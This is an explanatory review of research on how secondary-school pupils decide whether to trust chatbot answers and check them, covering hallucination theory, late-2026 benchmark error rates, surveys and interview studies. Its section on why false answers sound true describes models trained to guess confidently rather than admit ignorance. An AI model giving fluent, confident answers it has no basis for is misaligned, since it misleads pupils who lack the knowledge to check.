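# How secondary-school pupils decide whether to trust a chatbot's answers, and how they check for errors

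## Trust, reliance and checking, and how often chatbots are wrong

Many secondary-school pupils, aged about 11 to 18, now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek about their schoolwork. These programs use a large language model to answer in ordinary written language. Their answers are usually right but sometimes wrong, and pupils often ask about subjects they do not yet know well. Researchers in education and psychology study how pupils decide whether to believe an answer, how they check it, and what they do when they find a mistake.

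Suppose a sixteen-year-old is doing homework on the photoelectric effect, in which light falling on a metal knocks electrons out of it. She remembers little of the lesson from a week ago, so she asks a chatbot what happens when the light gets brighter. It wrongly answers that each electron leaves the metal with more energy. Brighter light of the same colour actually frees more electrons, and their maximum energy depends on the light's frequency, or colour. She may still accept the chatbot's answer because it fits common sense, is neatly written with the proper vocabulary, and gives her something to put on the worksheet.

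A pupil's trust in a chatbot's answer is how far she believes it. She relies on the answer when she writes it on her worksheet. Before that, she can check it internally, by comparing it with what she already knows or looking for contradictions in it, or externally, by comparing it with a textbook or website or asking a teacher.

Lee and See distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, in *Trust in automation*, their 2004 review of research on how people work with autopilots, navigation systems and factory controllers. Lack of time, the effort of using the machine and people's confidence in their own ability can all keep reliance from matching trust. A pupil with ten minutes left before class may copy an answer she only half believes. Another may believe the whole answer but write her own version because the teacher will ask her to explain it at the board. Whether pupils say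 they trust ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of what they copy from it.

People can rely on a machine too much or too little, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. With chatbots, over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, which requires more than one overall level of confidence. Lee and See use the word "specificity" for trust that follows a machine's abilities from function to function and moment to moment. A pupil with specific trust might accept a chatbot's definition of momentum but check the page number it gives for a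 quotation.

Researchers can mistake general wariness for good judgement if they count only the wrong answers that pupils accept. Suppose two pupils each get 20 answers from a chatbot, 18 right and 2 wrong. One accepts them all, so she over-relies twice and never under-relies. The other has heard bad things about chatbots and rejects half of his answers at random. On average, he rejects one wrong answer and nine right ones. He over-relies half as often as she does, so he would be recorded as the more critical thinker, but he is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, an ability that psychologists call discrimination.

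People who tend to trust machines can still be good at noticing when they fail. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

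### Why a false answer reads like a true one

A language model learns from a very large body of writing which strings of words are likely, and composes its answers accordingly. That writing gives it more examples of how sentences are built than of any particular fact. A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement that is false or has no basis.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models would produce false statements even if every sentence in their training text were true. Their proof relies on a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. Producing only valid statements is therefore at least as hard as sorting them, and the model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error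 rate when sorting. Where facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, sorting is easy and the model seldom makes mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to hallucinate on at least a fifth of them.

Asked for Kalai's birthday in May 2025 and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, three popular models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 4 Scout) each gave a wrong title, including the plausible-sounding "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning".

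Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but most of the tests they use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A pupil taking a multiple-choice exam marked this way should guess rather than leave a blank, and a model tuned to do well on such tests also learns to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings guide this later training also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so they may rate a plausible invention above an admission of ignorance. A confident tone is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is true, because training encourages it in right and wrong answers alike.

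Researchers disagree about how far chatbots' error rates can improve. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites both a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input and findings by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. These results are compatible, because the proof doesn't establish how often a model will hallucinate on homework questions, and a model with a usable signal of doubt can learn to decline to answer.

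The birthday argument is mildly reassuring for school questions. It suggests that chatbots are more likely to be wrong about rare details, such as a minor date or the source of a quotation, than about the photoelectric effect, which appears in a great many textbooks and web pages. But rarity is not the only cause of errors. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, an error a pupil could catch by looking at the word.

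### Judging the claim or judging the source

Most school questions are harder to settle than that. An internal check requires knowledge, but people ask most about what they do not know. For example, a pupil who could immediately see that brighter light does not give each electron more energy would probably not have needed to ask. Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, similarly argues that hallucinations are most likely to mislead learners who have too little prior knowledge to evaluate what they read.

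According to the psychologists Rainer Bromme and Susan Goldman, as summarised in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, lay people often cannot evaluate a scientific claim directly and may have to decide whom to trust before they can decide what is true. *Informed trust in science*, an article on the COVID-19 pandemic, gives the example of someone who wants to know whether the new mRNA vaccines could have long-term effects on their genes. That person could evaluate the claim itself, which takes a good deal of biology, or decide which experts to believe. Science educators call these first-hand and second-hand evaluation. In *Third-hand evaluation of science-related information*, Bielik and Krell (2025) want schools to also teach readers to attend to their own biases. A pupil's wish to finish a worksheet is one such bias.

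Second-hand evaluation is a sensible fallback when the source is a person. *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information* lists three things people look for: expertise (relevant knowledge), integrity (keeping to the rules of their profession) and benevolence (concern for other people's interests). Much of this trust comes from institutions. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. People trust a school textbook in a similar way, because of its named authors, its publisher and the teacher who chose it.

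This scheme fits chatbots badly. A chatbot has no profession whose rules it could break, and no field of expertise. It answers questions about electrons, the Congress of Vienna and the French subjunctive in the same even tone, though its reliability may differ a great deal between them. Zhou (2026), in *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, an interview study with Chinese pupils, remarks that chatbots can simulate expertise through technical vocabulary and confident wording without showing the basis of their statements. The cues that would mark out a human expert are therefore present whether or not the answer is right. Chatbots that search the web and link to what they find partly solve this problem, because a pupil who opens the link can judge the page as a source.

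The remaining basis for trust is the machine's track record, which Lee and See call "performance". Their other two are an understanding of how the machine works and of what its designers meant it for. A pupil has plenty of experience of a chatbot's performance, but it is flawed evidence because she remembers every error she misses as a correct answer. She will miss many errors in subjects she knows little about, so her impression of the chatbot will be too good where she most needs it to be accurate, and an independent count of its errors would help.

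### How often they are wrong in late 2026

One such count comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to score AI models. Its best-known figure is the "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

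The firm calculates the 59% figure as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, which also include those it answered partially or declined. The figure therefore does not mean that the chatbot is wrong more often than right. Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 correctly. It got 11% of the other 42 wrong, which is between four and five questions, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest.

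The table shows the same calculation for five models. The figures marked "about" are calculated from those that Artificial Analysis published. GPT-6.2 Astra has a range because the firm's November article gives only the model's rank for correct answers, second to Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model, effort setting and date | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of answers plainly right or wrong |
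|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum, late 2026 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% | about 87% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum, November 2026 | 59% | about 65–79% | about 12–21% | about 76–86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum, October 2026 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high, October 2026 | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high, October 2026 | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 96% |

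The last column comes closest to what the pupil with the worksheet needs, which is the chance that the answer in front of her is right. On these questions, a plain answer from Argon is right about 24 times in 25, and one from Claude Opus 5.5 about four times in five. But Argon gives a correct answer to only about half of the questions. That may be acceptable for homework, because a pupil who reads "I don't know" at least learns that she should open the textbook.

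The figures in the table are not error rates for school questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the original test, described in *AA-Omniscience*, from academic and industry sources on 42 "economically relevant" topics, in fields that include law, health and software engineering. When it launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The firm has since made the test harder by removing "saturated" questions, which no longer separate good models from weaker ones, for the October 2026 version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A question on the photoelectric effect would probably have been among them. The same models should therefore do better on ordinary homework than the table suggests, but it is hard to say by how much.

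The effort setting also affects how often a model hallucinates. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google was still offering only to selected users at the end of October, has a hallucination rate of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. Most pupils will not know which setting, or even which model, produced the answer they see.

Some reported error rates are much higher. Voronoi, a data graphics website, reports that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases in tests by the European Broadcasting Union. Those tests are a poor guide to physics homework at the end of 2026, because they date from 2025 and concerned news, where a model may have little or nothing about the event in its training text.

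Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gets 2% of pupils' school questions wrong, and that the errors fall at random. More than a third of pupils who each asked fifty questions would get no wrong answers. Most of the others would get one or two, and would learn from them only if they recognised the errors.

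## What pupils say in surveys about trusting and checking answers

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*. By the autumn of 2025, 54% had used a chatbot for schoolwork. Of all the teenagers, 23% did a little of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some, and 10% did all or most. They used chatbots to research a topic (48%), solve a maths problem (43%) or edit something they had written (35%). About half of all the teenagers called chatbots at least somewhat helpful for schoolwork, and only 3% called them little or no help. These ratings are weak evidence of trust, because a wrong answer can also seem helpful to a pupil with a deadline.

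*Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), Common Sense Media's survey of 1,017 American teenagers in April and May 2026, found a higher share using AI for schoolwork, at 70%. Growth may explain some of the difference, but the 70% also includes users of any AI tool, such as the writing assistant Grammarly. About 48% of all the teenagers (68% of the AI users) used an all-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT, which is close to Pew's figure.

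Use of AI for schoolwork rises with age. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Among those who used AI, 12% of the 9- to 12-year-olds used it for schoolwork every day, compared with 24% of those aged 13 to 15 and 30% of those aged 16 to 17. When asked whom they would turn to first for help with schoolwork, 14% of the youngest group and 38% of the oldest chose a chatbot.

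The National Literacy Trust's *Annual Literacy Survey* found that 79.0% of young people aged 13 to 18 in the United Kingdom used generative AI in early 2026, up from 66.5% a year earlier.

### What pupils report about trust and checking

Pupils in Bradford, a city in northern England, reported very little trust. For *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*, Yap, Orben and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 from three inner-city schools in the 2024/25 school year. About 72% were of Pakistani heritage and 88% lived in the most deprived fifth of English neighbourhoods, so Yap and colleagues warn against treating them as typical of Bradford or England.

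*Young people's use of generative AI to support literacy in 2025* (Picton, Clark and Bonafede, 2025) reports on a much larger survey by the National Literacy Trust, a charity. In early 2025, about 50,000 young people aged 13 to 18 answered its questions about AI. Those who had heard of generative AI then said how far they agreed with statements about using it. The latest figures in the table below are from 2025 because the Trust's key findings for 2026 include no figure on checking.

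In November 2025, the polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,018 UK children aged 8 to 17 for the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026). The charity Childnet led the survey's design. Nominet, the company that runs .uk web addresses, paid for the research and reported the answers on trust and checking in its summary, *Awareness, transparency, and trust*.

Neither Common Sense Media survey has a direct question about trusting or checking answers. The nearest item in the March survey is a true-or-false statement about what AI can do. In the later survey, teenagers ticked the ways they used AI for schoolwork. One option was to get an answer and fix or improve it using what they already knew, which comes close to an internal check.

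| Survey and date | Who answered | Question or statement | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yap and colleagues, 2024/25 | Bradford pupils, 12–15 | When I use AI, I trust the answers | Entirely 4.1%, somewhat 20.2%, undecided 22.6%, not really 13.7%, not at all 39.4% |
| Yap and colleagues, 2024/25 | Bradford pupils, 12–15 | When I use AI, I verify the answers | Almost always 9.0%, sometimes 17.7%, every once in a while 13.3%, rarely 12.4%, never 47.5% |
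| Picton and colleagues, early 2025 | UK, 13–18, had heard of generative AI | I check what AI tells me, as it might be wrong | Agree 42.8% (39.9% in 2024) |
| Picton and colleagues, early 2025 | UK, 13–18, had heard of generative AI | For homework, I usually just copy what AI tells me | Agree 25.1% (20.9% in 2024) |
| Nominet, November 2025 | UK, 8–17 | I believe everything AI tells me | Agree 31%, neither 23%, disagree 43% |
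| Nominet, November 2025 | UK, 8–17 | I often check if what AI tells me is correct | Agree 54% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US, 9–17 | AI can tell true things from false ones | True 42%, false 35%, don't know 23% |
| Common Sense Media, April–May 2026 | US, 13–17, use AI for schoolwork | Ways of using AI (several allowed) | Use an answer as it is 25%, reword it 31%, fix or improve it from own knowledge 35% |

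The statements in the table are shortened, and some are paraphrases.

Other surveys give a mixed picture. Picton and colleagues cite a Department for Education survey from March 2025, in which 57% of pupils aged 14 to 16 agreed that information from AI could be false or misleading. They also cite the regulator Ofcom, which asked AI users aged 13 to 17 to compare news articles written by AI and by people. Of these users, 36% would trust the AI's article less, 35% would trust both equally and 17% would trust the AI's more. *Portuguese secondary school students' perceptions regarding the use of ChatGPT* (Callado, Saúde and Araújo, 2025) surveyed 114 pupils aged 16 and 17 at one school in 2024. The pupils considered ChatGPT's answers highly reliable, often without evaluating them critically, which is almost the opposite of the result from Bradford.

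### Why the figures disagree

In one survey, 4% of Bradford pupils said they trust AI's answers entirely, while in another, 31% of UK children said they believe everything AI tells them. The surveys were about a year apart, but trust probably did not change enough in that time to explain the gap.

Some of the gap probably comes from the format of the questions. Bradford pupils chose from five degrees of trust. The children in Opinium's survey agreed or disagreed with a ready-made statement, and people tend to agree with such statements, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. The 43% who disagreed are also hard to interpret, because a child who believes nearly every answer and a child who believes none should both disagree that they believe everything.

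The two Common Sense Media surveys show how much wording can matter. In March 2026, 51% of children said their school or a teacher had told them during that school year how to judge whether information from AI is accurate. Some weeks later, only 26% of teenagers said a teacher had ever discussed this in class. The difference in ages doesn't explain the drop, since 58% of the teenagers in the March survey said yes. The March question covered any communication from the school, while the later one covered only discussion in class and asked teenagers to tick items on a list, where it is easy to skip one.

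Surveys also differ in what they count as "AI". The UK Safer Internet Centre's survey includes voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which about 40% of the children used every day. A child who mainly asks Alexa for the weather has good reason to believe its answers. Nearly three in ten of the children surveyed were also aged 8 to 10, and so still in primary school.

The true-or-false item in Common Sense Media's March survey counts "false" as the correct answer, on the grounds that AI cannot tell true things from false ones. This is debatable, given Kadavath and colleagues' findings on models' signals of doubt. A pupil might also answer "probably true" because she has noticed that chatbots are usually right. The 42% who chose "true" may have too much faith in AI, but the item doesn't show how many of them would accept a particular wrong answer.

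Many of the young people who answered Picton and colleagues' questions about checking had not used generative AI, since only 66.5% of those who had heard of it said they had used it. If none of the non-users agreed that they check AI's answers, the 42.8% who agreed overall would amount to about 64% of users. By the same reasoning, the 25.1% who said they usually just copy could amount to up to 38% of users. Those who did not agree that they check may still do so sometimes. In 2024, about 40% said they checked, 20% said they did not, and the other 40% gave neither answer.

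Pupils may also give answers that make them look careful. The Trust's statement on checking includes a reason to check ("as they might be wrong"), which hints at the right answer. The Bradford pupils were surveyed through their schools, and Yap and colleagues suggest that the oldest, who were approaching national exams, may have been wary of admitting how much they used AI. But a quarter of the young people in the Trust's survey admitted to copying, so some are willing to give answers that make them look careless.

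### Low trust and little checking in Bradford

More than half of the Bradford pupils had little or no trust in AI's answers, yet nearly half never checked them. Yap and colleagues see this as a possible gap in AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and fails and the ability to use it accordingly. But 26.5% of the pupils said they never use AI for any of the purposes listed. If those pupils also answered the questions on trust and checking, the natural choices were "not at all" and "never", because there was no option for "I don't use it".

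The paper's tables do not show how many pupils answered each question, but the published percentages suggest that many did. For small groups, the number can be worked out from the percentages. In Year 8, the youngest group, the percentages for trust are 7.5, 21.3, 12.5, 11.3 and 47.5. These fit 6, 17, 10, 9 and 38 pupils out of 80, although the sample included 432 pupils from that year. The same calculation for the other year groups gives totals of about 596 answers on use, 563 on trust and 547 on checking.

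Of the 596 pupils, about 158 said they never use AI, which leaves 438 users. But 563 pupils answered the question on trust, so at least 125 of them must have been non-users, unless some pupils answered it after skipping all the questions on use.

Non-users could account for most of the distrust. If all 158 answered both questions and ticked "not at all" and "never", excluding them would lower the share with no trust from 39% to about 16% and the share who never check from 48% to about 26%. It would raise the share who check at least sometimes from 27% to 38%. This is the extreme case, since some non-users probably skipped the questions or ticked something else.

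Even then, about a quarter of users would never check. Some may have no need to, because they distrust the answers and do not rely on them. That would be sensible, and more checking would only waste their time. A pupil who asks a chatbot for story ideas or a picture also has little to verify.

It cannot explain every case, however. About 260 pupils said they never check answers, but only about 222 said they have no trust in them at all. If these pupils answered both questions, at least 38 or so never check answers that they do not entirely distrust. Some could be non-users who were undecided about trust. Others may be careless and rely on answers they only half trust. Such carelessness seems common, since 25% in the Trust's survey said they usually just copy.

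Pupils who don't use chatbots probably explain much of the odd result, but the published figures don't show how much of the rest is sensible distrust and how much is carelessness. Researchers can apply for the individual data and compare each pupil's survey responses on use, trust and checking. They would also need to find out what the pupils who never check do with the chatbot's answers.

Together, the British surveys suggest that roughly four to six in ten young people who use AI would say they check its answers at least sometimes. The estimate is 38% in Bradford if all the non-users are removed as above, 54% in Nominet's survey, and at most 64% in the Trust's. Nominet's figure needs little correction because 97% of the children had used some form of AI.

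### Boys and girls, younger and older pupils

Boys in Bradford reported trusting AI answers more than girls did, and also checking them more. About 31% of boys trusted the answers somewhat or entirely, compared with 19% of girls, while 41% of boys and 53% of girls never checked. Girls were slightly more likely not to use AI, but this does not explain the whole gap in checking. If all the non-users ticked "never", about 20% of the boys who use AI never check, compared with 32% of the girls who use it.

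In the far larger National Literacy Trust survey, almost equal shares of boys (42.8%) and girls (42.6%) agreed that they check what AI tells them. Girls were slightly more likely to say they usually just copy (26.6%, against 23.5% of boys). The Bradford gap may therefore be specific to those three schools or to the wording of the question.

It may also reflect boys' confidence. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 25% of boys and 15% of girls said they knew "a lot" about how AI works, but boys did no better on the true-or-false statements. Boys who overestimate their knowledge of AI may also overestimate how often they check its answers, although neither survey tested this.

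The age difference in the Trust's survey is much larger. Among those aged 16 to 18, 58.5% said they check and 10.0% said they usually just copy, compared with 40.9% and 26.8% of those aged 13 to 16. The two groups were about equally likely to have used AI, so non-users cannot explain the difference. Older pupils may find it easier to spot mistakes because they know more. But many young people in England leave school at 16 for a college or an apprenticeship, so those who remain may have been more careful to begin with.

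Enjoyment of reading matters nearly as much as age. Picton and colleagues found that 52.8% of pupils who enjoy reading check what AI tells them, compared with 38.3% of those who don't. Keen readers may be better at checking, more interested in the answer, or more willing to do schoolwork.

Among the Bradford pupils, who were all aged 12 to 15, checking did not clearly rise with age. The youngest were the most likely to use AI every day, to have no trust in it and never to check it. They were also the least likely to be non-users, so non-use cannot explain their lack of trust and checking. But only about 80 of them answered, so their figures could easily be off by ten percentage points.

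### What "I check" leaves open

Pupils who say they check answers may mean that they compare every chatbot answer with a textbook, reread one now and then, or ask the same chatbot whether it is sure. Some may instead mean that they use the chatbot to check their own answers, which 43% of American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork do, according to Common Sense Media's later survey.

Pupils can also be wrong about their own abilities. In the March survey, 37% of the children who said they knew a lot about AI gave the expected answer on whether it can tell true from false, compared with 35% of all the children. The question is a flawed test, but it is one of the few in these surveys with a marked answer that can be compared with what pupils say about themselves. Parents are not much help in checking what pupils report, because they often do not know how their children use AI. In the survey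 for the UK Safer Internet Centre, 54% of children said they used AI to help with homework or studying, while only 31% of parents thought that their child did.

In Nominet's survey, 54% of the children said they often check what AI tells them, but only 17% said they had seen AI give false information or make things up. Even if all of that 17% were frequent checkers, about two thirds of the frequent checkers had never noticed a false answer. The AI tools they used may have given them few false answers, or the children may have checked false answers and still believed them. The survey responses would be the same in either case.

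The OECD's PISA tests asked 15-year-olds how they use chatbots. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reports lower scores where the chatbot wrote the essay, unless lessons had taught pupils to check its output. These results link what pupils say they do with how well they perform, but they don't show which of a chatbot's errors a pupil caught. A trial planned for 2027 in English schools, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, will come closer to showing this by exploring how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI.

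To find out whether checking works, researchers need to know which answers were wrong and whether each pupil accepted them. Experiments with planted errors provide this information.

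## What makes an answer look reliable to a pupil

Surveys rarely record why pupils trust a chatbot, but an interviewer can ask. Between April and June 2025, Zhou interviewed 21 pupils aged 15 to 18 in a major city in Southwest China, taking each one back through a piece of homework and asking what they thought when the chatbot's answer appeared. Eleven went to a "key" high school, which selects stronger pupils, and ten to an ordinary one. All had used chatbots for science for at least three months.

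Each pupil spoke to the interviewer by video for about an hour. In trial interviews with three other pupils, Zhou had found that broad questions drew general answers. Zhou therefore replaced the draft question "Do you trust GenAI in science learning?" with a request to describe a recent task and explain why the pupil had used a chatbot for it. Follow-up questions covered what the pupil had typed, what the chatbot answered and what the pupil did with the answer. Zhou then sorted the transcripts into themes and counted how many pupils had mentioned each one.

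### Fluent wording, tidy layout and a confident tone

Sixteen of the 21 pupils said they had at first trusted answers because of how they looked and sounded. One recalled an answer "full of technical terms that I barely understand", written so confidently that the pupil's first reaction was to believe it. Another admitted lacking the knowledge to tell whether explanations of new physics concepts were wrong, and so accepted them if they were fluent and used the right terms.

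Pupils may be mistaken about what persuaded them, so experiments are a useful check on their accounts. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reports an experiment with 1,222 people, who were not school pupils. They received information on general-knowledge topics that seemed to come from a chatbot, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia. The content was the same in each case, and for half of the topics it contained factual errors or contradicted itself. Overall, people judged the information more credible when it was presented as conversation.

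An answer's layout can also make it look reliable. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed 26 American middle-school girls screenshots of five answers from an early version of ChatGPT. Three were wrong, but the girls judged those three correct 59% of the time. The wrong answer that most girls accepted (73%) gave instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. Girls believed it because the steps were numbered. One girl thought a faulty list of research papers looked right because it gave dates.

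The third wrong answer showed its working for a long multiplication. In one of the two groups, some girls noticed problems in the working and did the sum themselves, and others followed their example. Only 36% of that group accepted the answer, compared with 67% of the other group, where very few tried the sum. The groups had just 14 and 12 members, but the checking plausibly explains the difference. Visible working can mislead pupils who notice it without going through it, even though it helps those who do.

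Some of the girls also trusted the multiplication because a computer had done it. One found the error "very shocking" because she had thought a chatbot could not get a maths question wrong. That belief is reasonable for calculators, but a language model doesn't produce answers the way a calculator does.

A confident tone may appeal more to younger pupils than to older ones. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 24 pupils aged 10 to 13 and 15 aged 14 to 18 made their own chatbots. They set how confident each chatbot sounded on a scale from 1 to 3. The younger pupils' chatbots averaged 2.62 and the older pupils' 2.29. The older pupils chose higher settings than the younger ones for transparency, meaning how openly a chatbot explained its reasoning and limits (2.59, against 2.28). Age may not be the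 cause of these differences, because the younger pupils attended a two-day camp and the older ones a six-week online course. Ozturk and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

One of the younger pupils clearly understood that a chatbot can sound confident without being right. This pupil built one chatbot to give wrong answers and turned its confidence "way up". The pupil also built one for schoolwork and set its confidence to medium so that it would accept corrections.

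Fluent wording and tidy layout, like a confident tone, are poor guides to accuracy. A university student quoted in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) said that ChatGPT's writing "sounds great if you skim it" but does not really say anything. A reader who slows down can notice empty writing without knowing the subject, but a false date in a clear sentence is harder to spot because it looks just like a true one.

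### The wish to save time

Nineteen of Zhou's 21 pupils turned to chatbots to save time or reduce their workload. One, who had too much physics homework every night, saved at least an hour a day by pasting the questions into DeepSeek and getting the full steps and answers. Another used a chatbot to summarise chapters when six exams were approaching.

Greek teenagers gave the same reason in *Secondary School Students' Perspectives on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Ντρενογιάννη, Μακρή and Πριμεράκης, 2026), which reports interviews with 15 users aged 14 to 18, most of them at state upper-secondary schools. Many had worried that their parents would find out how they used ChatGPT, so the researchers gave them a questionnaire in advance and promised confidentiality. All 15 said their days were full of school, private lessons and other activities.

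Being in a hurry makes a pupil more willing to use an answer before deciding whether to believe it, but gives her no reason to think it is true. She can therefore rely heavily on a chatbot without trusting it much. According to Zhou, pupils who mainly wanted to finish tended to accept answers provisionally and question them later only if something seemed obviously wrong.

Chatbots also let pupils skip the search for sources, which used to slow them down. One of the Greek teenagers pointed out that Google only offers sources to search through, while ChatGPT produces the text. Ντρενογιάννη and colleagues argue that even a pupil who copies from Google must find, judge and choose between sources. She may do this badly, but she is likely to see more than one account of the subject. A pupil who gets a ready-made answer has to make an extra effort to find a second account.

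### The stakes and the teacher's rules

Twenty of Zhou's 21 pupils trusted chatbots more for some tasks than for others. One liked chatbots' ideas for a general essay about science but "wouldn't dare fully trust" them to design an experiment on Newton's second law. Another never took their answers on trust when doing practice problems for the college entrance exam, but trusted them more for homework that the teacher would not mark carefully.

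Unlike the second pupil, the first was distinguishing between kinds of work. A suggestion for an essay can be dull, but it is seldom wrong in the way a faulty experiment is, so it makes sense to accept it more readily. This is close to what Lee and See mean by specific trust.

The second pupil was distinguishing between the consequences of an error. A mechanics problem is just as hard for a chatbot whether it comes from a worksheet or an exam paper, so pupils have good reason to check an answer when the stakes are high, but no reason to believe one just because the stakes are low. Pupils also learn methods from homework that they later use in exams, so an error in an unmarked worksheet may do more harm than it seems to.

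The Greek teenagers made a similar calculation about whole subjects. They used chatbots mostly in subjects they felt weak in or considered secondary to their plans. They may have cared less about mistakes in the secondary subjects.

Several of Zhou's pupils (the paper gives no number) also adjusted to their teachers' rules. Some teachers allowed limited use, some discouraged copying and others banned chatbots. These rules are a weak guide to accuracy, because a teacher may ban chatbots to make pupils practise, however good the answers are, or allow them without having tested them on the topic. A rule helps pupils judge accuracy when the teacher explains where the chatbot tends to go wrong. Few of the Greek teenagers could have had such advice. They said hardly any of their teachers had seriously engaged with AI, and one pupil said they all taught as if it did not exist.

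### What the pupil already knows

Knowledge of the subject is the most reliable of these guides, because a pupil can use it to judge the claim itself. Zhou found that, even on first reading an answer, pupils who felt confident in their science were less impressed by fluent, technical wording. The interviews included no science test, however, so the pupils' confidence may not have matched their knowledge.

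In Greece, pupils who were good at science thought chatbots unsuitable for it. One boy said that the solutions often contained mistakes and were sometimes too advanced for him. Pupils who lacked confidence in science, or who were heading for the humanities, used chatbots to solve exercises in physics, chemistry and maths. So the pupils best able to spot a chatbot's mistakes were the least likely to use it for these exercises. Zhou sees the same danger in China, where the pupils who most need help may be the least able to judge the answers they get.

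Pupils can have reasons besides accuracy to avoid chatbots. One Greek girl did not use them for Ancient Greek partly because they were not much help with the exercises, but also because she wanted to be good at the subject by herself.

Subject knowledge can also mislead a pupil about where chatbots fail. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that university computer engineering students noticed hallucinations most often in coding and technical topics, which they knew best. Similarly, a school pupil who is good at chemistry and weak at history could easily conclude that chatbots are unreliable in chemistry but reliable in history.

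Two of Zhou's 21 pupils were sceptical from the start, but the paper doesn't explain why. Their doubt was useful if they knew enough science to see faults in the answers, but if they simply disliked chatbots, it would have led them to reject right answers along with wrong ones. Another 16 pupils trusted the wording, and the paper leaves the first reactions of the other three unclear.

### Knowing how chatbots work

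Knowledge of AI seems to matter less than knowledge of the subject. The evidence is a study by Federico Valeri, Pernilla Nilsson and Anne-Marie Cederqvist, summarised in Halmstad University's *Thoughtful choices when upper-secondary school students use AI in their schoolwork*. They surveyed 450 pupils on science and technology programmes in southern Sweden in March 2024 and interviewed 12 the following month. More than 62% of those surveyed felt they knew enough to use AI in their studies, but most had very little understanding of how it works.

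The 12 pupils nevertheless had sensible strategies. They told ChatGPT that they were in upper-secondary school and which subject they were studying, and they refined their questions when an answer was poor. They knew it could make up facts, so they did not ask it purely factual questions. Pupils who knew little about AI used these strategies just as well as those who knew more, which surprised Valeri. The pupils had started by using ChatGPT like a search engine and had improved with practice. They said they used it better when they had been in class and knew more about the subject.

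The pupils' rule about facts is only partly sound, because common facts are safer to ask about than rare ones, and explanations can be wrong too. The researchers called the strategies good because they resembled well-known advice on writing prompts, but did not report whether pupils who used them accepted fewer wrong answers.

### Trust and personality in Shanghai

Some pupils might be more trusting by temperament. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between temperament and trust among 152 chatbot users, average age 16, at three schools in Shanghai. A questionnaire measured their AI literacy, social anxiety, resilience (how well they recover from setbacks) and ego identity (a settled sense of who one is). It also contained 12 statements about trust, for example that chatbots act in the user's best interest.

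Only resilience had a clear link with trust across the whole group, and it was weak. The correlation was 0.18, so resilience accounts for about 3% of the differences in trust. Socially anxious pupils trusted chatbots less only if they were older than about sixteen and a half. Boys scored higher on trust than girls (39.1 out of 60 against 34.5), as they did in Bradford.

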